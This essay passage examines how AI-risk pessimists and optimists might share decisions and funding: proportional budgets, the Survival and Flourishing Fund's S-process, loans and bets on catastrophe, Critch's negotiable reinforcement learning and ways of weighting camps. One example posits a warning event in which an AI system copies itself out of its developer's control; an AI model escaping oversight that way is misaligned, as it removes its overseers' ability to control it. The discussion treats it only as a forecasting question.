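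Dividing resources in proportion to credence gives no advice when the options are discrete. A bystander who can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing a man in front of it can't push him 10% of the way to satisfy a theory with 10% credence. Dividing resources can also be reckless. In a variant of the Miners case, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The decider splits her credence equally between a theory that counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's and one that counts it a quarter as much. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. If she blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, but if she divides her bricks between the shafts, all the animals die.

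| Action | Value if canaries count equally | Value if canaries count for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

The third difficulty is that two shares can cancel out. Under one theory, a donor should fund a fertility programme, and under another, she should fund contraception. If she splits the money equally, the effects offset each other and she achieves nothing by either standard. Funding malaria nets instead would do some good by both standards, though much less by each than funding that theory's preferred option. Similarly, if pessimists paid for a campaign to halt AI and optimists paid for one against a halt, the two would largely offset each other.

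Making the proportional split the fallback solves this, because the agents can then depart from it by contract. In the last example, suppose each theory values spending the whole budget on its favourite programme at 10, on the rival programme at −10 and on nets at 3. The equal split is worth 0 to both (5 − 5). Spending everything on nets is worth 3 to both, so the agents agree to that. When several contracts are possible, the Nash solution selects one. In Jane's case there is no contract to make, so the proportional split stands.

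For discrete choices, a lottery weighted by credence replaces the shares of money, much as in the moral parliament. In the mineshaft case, the lottery is worth 15 to the first agent and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither shaft gives them 18 and 9, so they agree to do that before the draw. The article gives 16 and 8, which don't match its own count of survivors, but the agents would agree either way. In the running case, the agents agree on Conditional for the same reason.

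In the trolley case the agents have nothing to trade, which leaves a 10% chance of pushing the man. One of Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they also offer the version that adopts the most likely outcome without holding the lottery.

One argument for the market model is that it handles demanding moral theories well. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car. He mostly believes that giving the money to charity would be admirable but optional, though he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it away. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require the donation even if that credence is small, since giving is certainly permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. In the market model, the agent representing the ordinary view is indifferent to how its share is spent, so George may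 give everything, or give only the share belonging to Singer's view and spend the rest on the car. Critics could reply that this is too lenient, because it lets him keep most of the money even though doing so might be gravely wrong. The example won't persuade anyone who accepts the usual treatment of risk.

The main objection, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds, is that the outcome depends on how choices are grouped. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is split equally between utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. If she negotiates both choices together, each theory prevails on the choice it gives more weight, so she lets the two die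 and funds work on extinction risk. If she negotiates them separately, the theories have nothing to trade, and an even lottery settles each choice.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a decider's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should, but nobody can settle a plan for the rest of her life. This avoids an arbitrary choice in Jenny's case. It is less helpful to a foundation, which could decide on one grant, a year's budget or a ten-year programme, and might get a different answer each time. The 2018 plan to give each bucket its own standards made the grants easier to manage, but staff would then have to look deliberately for bargains across buckets.

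### Several recommenders and one budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly funds work on AI, divides money differently. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, who supplies the money, through a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". In 2025, twelve recommenders evaluated the applications, with six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The 2024 round also had twelve recommenders on three tracks (SFF, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

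Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for every application, which gives the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for a small research group highly and any further money much less. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions during the round. Tallinn draws up similar functions for the recommenders, based on how much he values deferring to each. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

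A recommender can direct money to a project that the other recommenders would reject, just as a worldview with its own bucket can. But the recommenders don't own fixed shares in Lloyd's sense, and the 2025 results were far from the original estimates.

| Source of recommendation | Estimated beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
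| Fairness track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Average of all recommenders | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The freedom and fairness tracks had the same number of recommenders and the same estimated budget, but nearly eight times as much money went through the freedom track. A proportional split would have fixed the shares in advance. In the S-process, they depend on the applications and on Tallinn's view of each recommender, which makes it more responsive to good opportunities but gives a minority worldview much less security.

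The last row of the table comes from SFF's Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that averages everyone's utility functions and gives each person equal influence. A single round therefore combined splitting the money with averaging utility functions, and the two methods favoured different projects. The table below shows the recommendations in thousands of dollars.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average |
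|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nearly all its money from one track, while FAR AI got most of its money from the average. This is roughly what one would expect if separate shares help projects with a few strong supporters and averaging helps projects with broad support. The figures aren't a clean test, though, because an allocation of zero doesn't necessarily mean disapproval. An organisation that has already received a large sum from one source may have less use for more.

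The round is also only indirect evidence about bargaining between AI pessimists and optimists. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists about $29 million of the $34.33 million total under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity. The money went to organisations working to secure humanity's future, so the recommenders were mostly choosing between ways to make AI go well. Someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% might object to the whole portfolio, however fairly the recommenders divided it.

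The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $20–40 million across all rounds in 2026, with recommendations due in autumn. The main track has six recommenders and an estimated $10–20 million, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The main track's budget is larger than those of the freedom and fairness tracks because SFF hopes its grants will serve those values and many others. New themed rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These separate rounds bring SFF closer to Open Philanthropy's buckets, since an animal charity in a themed round no longer has to compete with critics of AI laboratories for the same money.

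## What can camps gain by trading and betting with their shares?

A fixed share protects a camp's money but also keeps it from moving to where it would do the most good that year. Suppose a foundation gives its safety programme and its progress programme the same sums every year. In the first year, an extra $1 million buys 4 units of safety or 1 unit of progress. In the second year, it buys 1 unit of safety or 4 of progress. (The numbers are invented, and each programme counts units by its own standard.) If the progress programme lends the safety programme $10 million in the first year and gets it back a year later, safety gains 40 units and then loses 10, while progress loses 10 and then gains 40, so each ends up 30 units better off.

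Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* makes the argument in general form. A funder who spends the last $1 million on progress in the first year, instead of buying 4 units of safety, acts as if a unit of progress is worth at least 4 units of safety. In the second year, the same funder acts as if a unit of safety is worth at least 4 units of progress. No consistent set of values fits both choices, and wherever such a conflict exists, moving money between programmes and years can produce more of both goods. Finding these conflicts requires comparing projects across causes, and Sempere concedes that such estimates are still rudimentary for speculative work on the distant future. He guesses that improving them would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

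One reply is that the waste comes from fixing each year's budget, not from splitting money between worldviews. A foundation with a single worldview would have the same problem if it had to spend the same amount every year. In the example, the safety programme could spend $10 million of its own future budget early and the progress programme could save $10 million, and each would gain 30 units without trading with the other. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already let each bucket save money for later. So the objection is decisive against fixed yearly budgets, but much weaker against fixed shares of a foundation's capital.

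### Who sets the exchange rate?

The example assumed that the safety programme repays exactly what it borrowed, but the two programmes could agree on a different amount. The safety programme gains from the loan as long as it repays less than $40 million, and the progress programme gains as long as it receives more than $2.5 million. Sempere worries that negotiated rates are "dangling", because they depend on arbitrary things like each side's position, skill and stubbornness. He suspects that a funder would do better to ask herself how much she values each kind of outcome, and then aim for the greatest total value.

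Nash bargaining with equal weights, and no loan as the fallback, would set the repayment at $21.25 million, halfway between the two limits. But somebody has to choose the weights, so most of the arbitrariness in picking a figure shifts to that choice.

Defenders of separate shares answer that Sempere assumes a single set of values exists to be found. A person torn between worldviews may have no settled exchange rate between them, and an imagined negotiation may fairly describe how she would arrive at one. Critics object that if only one koala were left, a funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on that koala, even if the money could do far more for people. The usual answer is to give budgets to worldviews rather than causes, since a worldview that cares about animals normally cares about people too. Likewise, a budget for preventing catastrophes could move to pandemics if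 the danger from AI passed, but one reserved for AI safety could not.

### Five kinds of bargain

Loans are one of several ways in which camps with their own money can gain by dealing with each other.

| Bargain | What the camps do | When both gain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Pool money on a project that is neither camp's favourite | Each rates the project about half as good as its favourite, or better | No project scores well with both |
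| Trade | Each gives up something the other dislikes | Each minds the other's project more than it values its own | The harm runs in only one direction |
| Wager | Move money later, depending on events | The camps differ in their forecasts or attitudes to risk, or need money most in different circumstances | The loser can't or won't pay |
| Loan | One camp spends now and repays later | One camp's opportunities are more urgent | The borrower defaults, or the lender loses standing in the meantime |
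| Common cause | Help or restrain each other to protect something they share | They depend on the same donors, staff or reputation | One camp would do better by leaving |

Rethink Priorities' guide gives a rule of thumb that a compromise project should be at least half as good, in each camp's view, as that camp's favourite. This follows if two camps have equal budgets and neither values the other's favourite, because pooling their money then doubles the amount each camp sees going to something it values. With unequal budgets, the threshold for each camp is its share of the money. A camp with 80% needs the compromise to be at least 80% as good as its favourite, while a camp with 20% needs it to be only 20% as good. Diminishing returns raise the threshold, because doubling the money then less than doubles the good it does. Compromises are probably easiest between camps with similar views, such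 as people who want a halt to AI development and people who want strict licensing.

Trades need much less common ground, especially when the camps' projects would otherwise cancel out. A camp can also keep its project and pay to offset the damage. For example, someone who funds economic development might also fund vegan charities, because richer people tend to eat more meat. But advanced AI might harm animals or the climate, while animal charities have little effect on AI, so a camp that cares only about AI would have no selfish reason to pay for the harm.

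Pessimists about AI are likely to want to borrow, because they tend to think the next few years are decisive. They could ask other programmes for money now and promise generous repayment in twenty years. But a borrower who grows more alarmed every year may keep asking for more, and open-ended lending would remove the protection that a fixed share gives the lender. To guard against this, the borrower could name in advance the findings that would reassure it, though specifying them takes serious thought. Even a lender that is repaid can lose, because if the borrower uses the loan to build a successful field, the funder may come to find the borrower's worldview more credible and cut the lender's share.

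Camps with a common cause can use it to enforce other deals. Camps within the effective altruism movement share donors and staff, so a scandal in one can harm the others, and a camp that breaks its promises risks losing the others' support.

Both camps can gain from some bets even when they agree on the odds. Suppose both see a 50% chance that a new technique will make safety spending four times as effective. The progress camp agrees to pay the safety camp $10 million if the technique works, and to receive $12 million if it doesn't. On average, the progress camp gains $1 million. If $1 million normally buys one unit of safety, the safety camp gains 40 units if the technique works and loses 12 if it doesn't, so it gains 14 on average. Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements follow the same logic. But most proposed bets between AI camps depend on one side thinking the other's forecast is wrong.

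### Betting on a catastrophe

Pessimists who bet on extinction can't collect if they win. The economist Bryan Caplan's solution is that the optimist "prepays the pessimist" (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). The pessimist then has the use of the money before the world ends, and repays it with something extra if it doesn't.

In the running case, pessimists put the risk of Proceed at 25% and optimists put it at 0.1%. Optimists could pay pessimists $10 million now, and pessimists would repay an agreed sum if all goes well. Pessimists see a 75% chance of having to repay, so they gain in expectation if the sum is below $13.33 million (10 ÷ 0.75). Optimists see a 99.9% chance of being repaid, so they gain if it is above $10.01 million (10 ÷ 0.999). Ignoring interest, any sum in between benefits both camps by their own estimates. At $11.5 million, pessimists expect to gain about $1.4 million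 and optimists about $1.5 million.

The repayment a pessimist agrees to also indicates how high he thinks the risk is. Ignoring interest again, he should accept only if he puts the risk above one minus the ratio of payment to repayment. That threshold is 13% if he receives $10 million and promises to repay $11.5 million, and 50% if he promises to repay double what he receives.

The real bets have been double or nothing. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of extinction at around one in ten million a year, paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In return, Greg Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive (Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, 2024). Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and a roughly 90% chance of doom if it came. Grilo plans to give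 the proceeds to animal welfare, so the deal is also a loan from one cause to another. He expected to recover about 90% of what Colbourn promised, and needed to expect at least 60% for the bet to be worthwhile, assuming his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation.

In 2026 Colbourn also took $250 from Caplan in exchange for a promise to pay him $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030. Caplan had made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, but the wait to double his money was about twelve years, compared with less than four in the bet with Colbourn. The concerned group in the FRI study, whose median risk estimate was 20–25% for the whole period to 2100, would have had no reason to accept either of Colbourn's bets.

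Critics in the comments on Grilo's post asked why Colbourn didn't simply borrow. Doubling €10,000 in three years and eight months means paying about 21% a year on top of inflation. An ordinary loan would charge less, and no bank could collect after extinction either. Colbourn answered that he can't get a bank loan because he has no stable income, and that a loan backed by cryptocurrency would cost around 10% and might rise above 15%. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. Some commenters objected to this motive, because a bet made for publicity is weaker evidence of what the bettor believes. I think the comparison with a bank loan is the stronger objection. It suggests that bets on extinction mostly help pessimists who can't borrow elsewhere, and a large foundation's safety programme usually can.

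Such bets are also hard to enforce, because somebody who expects the world to end soon has little reason to keep enough money to repay the optimist. The optimist can ask for collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend now than if he had never bet, and could have donated his own money instead. Yudkowsky raised this objection, and several commenters repeated it. A house would be better collateral, since the owner can go on living in it, but one participant had heard second-hand that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

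A foundation could avoid some of this by betting only between its own programmes, since it controls both budgets. But the safety programme might lose a bet just as its funding collapsed, because the uneventful years that decided the bet had also made AI risk look less serious. Or a new pandemic threat might appear in the year repayment was due, and the foundation might find it hard to insist on repayment.

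Bets on events that leave everybody alive are easier to settle. Marcus, a sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and appointed judges. If AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs to be more than 91% confident for the bet to favour his side. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor put the chance of winning at about a quarter and the other at about 4%. They found it hard to define a crash, so they settled on revenue thresholds for three prominent companies. The 4% was mostly for flukes, such as fraud at one of the companies, which would decide the bet without providing much evidence about AI.

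These bets also work only if the camps disagree about the near future, but most of the disagreement in the FRI study was about later decades. Bets about later decades are slow to settle, and the pessimists can't collect on them.

### Shifting weight towards whoever predicted better

Camps can bet with influence instead of money. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how two parties with different beliefs should instruct a machine that acts for both of them. The parties could be two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

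In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it between them. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot's sensors will show a red tint and 10% sure they will show green, while Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the tint is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

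A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can't do this. If neither has more than two thirds of the weight, it cuts the cake in half, and if one does, that person always gets everything, whatever the tint. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead choose, at each step, the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁ is the probability this party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far (given what the machine did), and E₁ is the value this party now expects from the action. The second party's terms are defined the same way. A red tint multiplies Alice's starting weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the robot gives Alice the cake.

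The same rule applies to AI camps. Suppose pessimists and optimists start with equal weights and disagree about the chance of a warning event, such as a system copying itself out of its developer's control within two years. Pessimists give it a 60% chance and optimists 10%. If it happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 6 to 1, so the pessimists have 86% of the influence. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9, and they have 31%. With the original values in the running case, and ignoring any change in the camps' own estimates of the risk, those weights would select Halt after a warning and Conditional without one.

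This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, which says how a rational person should revise her credences after new evidence. Critch's proof works by imagining a single decider who is unsure which party's outlook is correct. So if the camps share their values and differ only about facts, an efficient agreement between them looks the same as averaging by one person whose starting credences equal their weights. Bargaining still has to settle those weights, but it can't otherwise improve on averaging without making one of the camps worse off by its own judgment. Even the Nash solution with equal bargaining weights chooses Conditional, as an averager would if she gave the pessimists between 9% and 35% credence.

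If the camps also differ in their values, the better forecaster gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions. For instance, a camp that correctly predicted an AI-run cyberattack would also get more say over how to share out the profits from AI. Critch calls this a little counterintuitive, but any other rule would leave a bet that both camps wanted to make but hadn't made.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent to show the effect. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals. One thought every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other thought the ice was slippery enough to send a fifth of moves astray, and wanted it to reach goal 2. On a lake without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful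 moves in a row, which the second principal had thought only 17% likely, it turned towards goal 1. On a slippery lake, the first slip reduced the first principal's weight to zero, because that principal had thought slipping impossible. An AI optimist who called a warning event impossible would likewise lose all influence if it happened, and no later success could restore it.

The experimenters also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each position, by running 100 simulations from there under that principal's beliefs. On the lake without slipping, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A real government or company would be tempted to pull out at that point, so the agreement has to remain binding after a party starts losing.

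Other conditions may also fail. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from the disagreement. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to see it before she bets against him, and might give up some weight in exchange for it. Parties may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both parties do better than they would without a deal, since a policy that serves only one of them can also be Pareto optimal.

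### When both sides agree because one is wrong

In the warning-event example, each camp expects to end up with about 64% of the influence on average, although the two shares must add up to 100%. The pessimists see a 60% chance of having 86% and a 40% chance of having 31%, and the optimists' calculation gives the same average. Likewise, each side of the $10 million bet expected to gain about $1.4 million, though the bet creates no money.

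Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for this kind of agreement, which everyone accepts only because at least one party is mistaken. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) that it weakens the usual case for voluntary exchange. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, swapping fruit makes both better off, and neither preference can be wrong. But if Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, they can't both be right. Each would happily bet the other a dollar, but an observer has no reason to count the bet as an improvement.

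Banning every deal between people with different beliefs would go too far. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30%, but he will provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, because his expected gain is $0.8 million (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1). The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if Agnes shared Barry's estimate.

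To pass the proposed test, therefore, a deal must be one that everyone affected prefers by their own beliefs, and that they would all also prefer under at least one shared set of probabilities. The shared probabilities needn't belong to any of the parties. A regulator could apply the test without learning anyone's beliefs, knowing only what each party stands to gain or lose in each outcome.

The $10 million bet fails, because under any shared estimate of the risk, one camp's expected gain is the other's expected loss. The cake agreement fails too, because Alice does better than with half a cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The two-year loan and the wager on the safety technique both pass easily, the loan because it involved no disagreement. Colbourn's bet with Grilo may also pass. If both put the risk at 20%, Grilo would still expect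 enough repayment, and Colbourn would still gain if, as he believes, campaign money did more than twice as much good in 2024 as the same amount would in 2028.

In the running case, choosing Conditional over a coin toss between Halt and Proceed also passes. Each camp prefers Conditional under its own estimate of the risk and, because the camps share the same values, would still prefer it under the other's estimate. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule, that everybody must gain according to each party's beliefs, and this agreement satisfies that too. Pessimists and optimists can agree on it without either hoping to profit from the other's mistake.

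Gilboa and colleagues understand the objection that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs, just as they are entitled to their tastes, but think it doesn't apply to institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The same surely goes for a government betting with public money or public safety, and for a foundation whose programmes all spend one donor's fortune. If that donor has her own view of the risk, a bet between her programmes can't make her better off on average unless the money is more useful to the winner.

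In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later suggested that the test may be too narrow for people who can't assign single probabilities. Many people who think about AI may be in that position, if CSET is right that the uncertainty is mostly ignorance.

The test can also be too permissive, because it depends on which possible futures the model includes. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have a safe income and are considering a joint project. Abigail is certain that only she would profit from it, and Bart is certain that only he would. If the model also includes a future in which both do very well, the project passes, even though neither of them thinks that future can happen. This problem arises easily with AI, because somebody can always describe a future in which a new system makes everybody rich. The stricter rule from Gayer and colleagues avoids it by using only probabilities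 that the parties hold.

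## How much weight should each camp get?

Every method of sharing power between camps has to start from some set of weights, including Critch's rule, which then adjusts them as the camps' predictions succeed or fail. The main options are to weight each camp by a decision-maker's credence in its view, its number of adherents, its share of experts, its forecasting record, the quality of its advice, or the stakes it sees, or to give every camp equal weight. These options produce quite different weights, and a determined camp can manipulate nearly all of them.

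A camp's weight measures how credible someone finds it when that person is deciding alone, but it usually measures the camp's power when real camps negotiate. A company that owns the chips and employs the engineers has power over AI whether or not its forecasts are good, and it won't give up that power just because somebody shows that the other camp is more credible.

### Counting people

We could count all adherents, because everyone has to live with the result, or only experts, because they know more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the general public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If we treat everybody else as a pessimist, the pessimists' weight is 42.5%, 30.2%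 or 58.0%, depending on which group we count. This is a crude measure, since a person can expect AI to do good overall and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Where we draw the line between the camps matters just as much. In the AI Impacts survey, raising the threshold for pessimism from a 10% risk to a 25% risk cuts the pessimists' weight from 51% to 26%, even though the respondents' estimates stay the same.

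The wording of a question can have a much larger effect. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered with odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If weights were based on surveys like this, a camp that wrote the questions could greatly change its own weight.

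Camps can also recruit members or argue about who counts as an expert. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take up safety research, and enthusiasts to build products. A survey of either profession would then partly reflect the views that led people to join it.

### What forecasting records show

Weighting camps by their forecasting records seems fairer, because the scores depend on what actually happened. The best data come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that then occurred.

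| What AI systems achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, but a single mistake about the pace of AI progress could explain all of the superforecasters' errors. The results are therefore not a clear win for the pessimists, even though in FRI's later study the concerned group were all domain experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. If the two groups had started with equal weights, Critch's rule would give the specialists 79% after the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying all four results together would give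 them more than 98%, but that calculation treats the questions as independent.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. So whoever chooses the questions can influence which group scores better. A camp that knows its weight depends on its record will also want to be scored on easy questions or ones it has already studied.

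Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. These results support the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but that assumption failed in some areas, including AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a modest relationship. Still, neither camp can claim extra weight because the better forecasters agree with it.

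A forecast of catastrophe depends on what AI will be able to do, whether people will lose control of it, and whether they could recover. Benchmark questions mostly test the first of these, and the two groups in FRI's later study already agreed about AI's long-run capabilities. The specialists' better record of forecasting AI's results on mathematics tests therefore has little bearing on what divides the camps.

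Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a newer, more relevant survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, so the survey mostly tested pessimists' predictions.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
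| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster did well on most of the benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. They also overestimated public concern. If the strong reaction to GPT-4 was a reason for some of the concerned group to lower their estimates of catastrophe risk, a weaker reaction than expected is a reason to raise them again.

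The survey had too few optimists about risk to compare the camps. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.39). Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

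In FRI's 2026 panel, superforecasters and experts moved closer on how important AI will be. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Near-term forecasts are also going out of date quickly. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A system had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

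The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to find the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the specialists by nine to one under Critch's rule, though it would be weak evidence about whether anyone had lost control of the technology.

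The tournament's most useful result for setting weights may be that the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This result favours neither camp. It supports combining estimates, the approach bargaining was meant to replace, at least on questions that someone can eventually check.

### Advice and stakes

Supporters of the policy approach would weight camps by how useful their advice is. They concede that there is much less evidence about this than about forecasts, since a camp may offer advice on a dozen decisions when the decider faces only one. For AI there is almost no such evidence, because if a government halts a project, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, and both camps can claim that events proved them right.

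They suggest using predictions as a substitute, but giving more credit for being right about something surprising than for being precisely calibrated. This scoring rule would help the specialists in the FRI tournament, who took the possibility of rapid progress more seriously. It would also reward a camp for making many dramatic predictions and advertising the few that came true.

The same people think we should give extra weight to our own worldview, because we understand it well enough to apply it. This is sensible advice for somebody choosing a career, but on an AI board it would favour whichever camp was already in charge.

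Weights could also be based on stakes, so that whoever has more to lose has more say. In the running case, the gap between the best and worst options is 4.25 for the pessimists and 0.98 for the other camp, so weights proportional to these gaps give the pessimists 81%. But rescaling each camp's values to run from 0 to 1 and then weighting them by the original gaps just undoes the rescaling. The weighted sum gives the same ranking as ordinary averaging at equal credence, with Halt first. Stakes are also easy to exaggerate. If the pessimists alone claimed that catastrophe was worth −200, their gap would be 49.25 and their weight would rise to 98%.

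### Whose credence?

For one person deciding alone, the most natural way to weight each camp is by her credence in it. She can consider the surveys and forecasting records, discount the ones she distrusts, and settle on a figure. Manipulation is then mostly self-deception, since she may give slightly too much credence to the camp whose policy she already prefers.

Suppose she gives the pessimists 40% and the optimists 60%. If those weights are her credences that each camp is right about the risk, they imply her own estimate of the risk is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 10%, so she has averaged the camps after all. If she then bargains on their behalf, the Nash answer is Conditional, but her own estimate and values favour Halt, so she needs a reason to set her estimate aside.

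She might have a reason to bargain rather than average, but without one, bargaining only hides the averaging. The 40% may be a rough judgment that she trusts for dividing a budget but not for a calculation involving the end of the world. Or the camps may differ in their values, in which case her credences don't produce a single expected value.

Plant's proposal to give moral theories resources in proportion to credence faces a related objection. Critics say that a theory of decision-making should derive proportional shares, if they are correct, rather than assume them. The usual reply is that someone who is 80% confident in a theory will find it natural to let it direct 80% of her money, whereas few people have any intuition about what 80% of the "bargaining power" would mean. That may explain why the rule is attractive, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. The decider may also be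 unsure whether to bargain or average, and she then needs a way to choose between them.

Real camps don't agree on how likely each worldview is to be right, so they have to negotiate the weights, and a formula for that negotiation would need weights of its own. In practice, an existing institution usually sets them. A company's charter allocates board seats, a constitution allocates votes, and a donor decides how far to defer to each adviser. Such arrangements may be legitimate, but they rarely reflect how likely each camp is to be right about AI. Two rival governments have no shared charter, so their weights will depend largely on what each can achieve without the other's cooperation.

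### Weights from an original position

Supporters of the policy approach have suggested that the weights we assign today are our attempt to reconstruct a deal the worldviews would have made in an "original position". They would have negotiated before any of them knew which of many possible worlds it would end up in, and the weights reflect what they would have agreed for the actual one. Each would give up influence in worlds it thinks unlikely in exchange for influence in worlds it thinks likely. It would also trade for influence over the people who matter most to its plans. A worldview focused on AI risk, for example, might want more say over a computer security engineer than over a dentist.

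Suppose pessimists initially give an 80% chance to a world where AI advances very quickly, and optimists give it 30%. If the camps start with equal influence and trade in proportion to those probabilities, the pessimists get 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 73% of the influence in the fast world. In the slow world they get 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. So a camp's weight should depend on circumstances, and might reasonably be larger for some decisions than for others.

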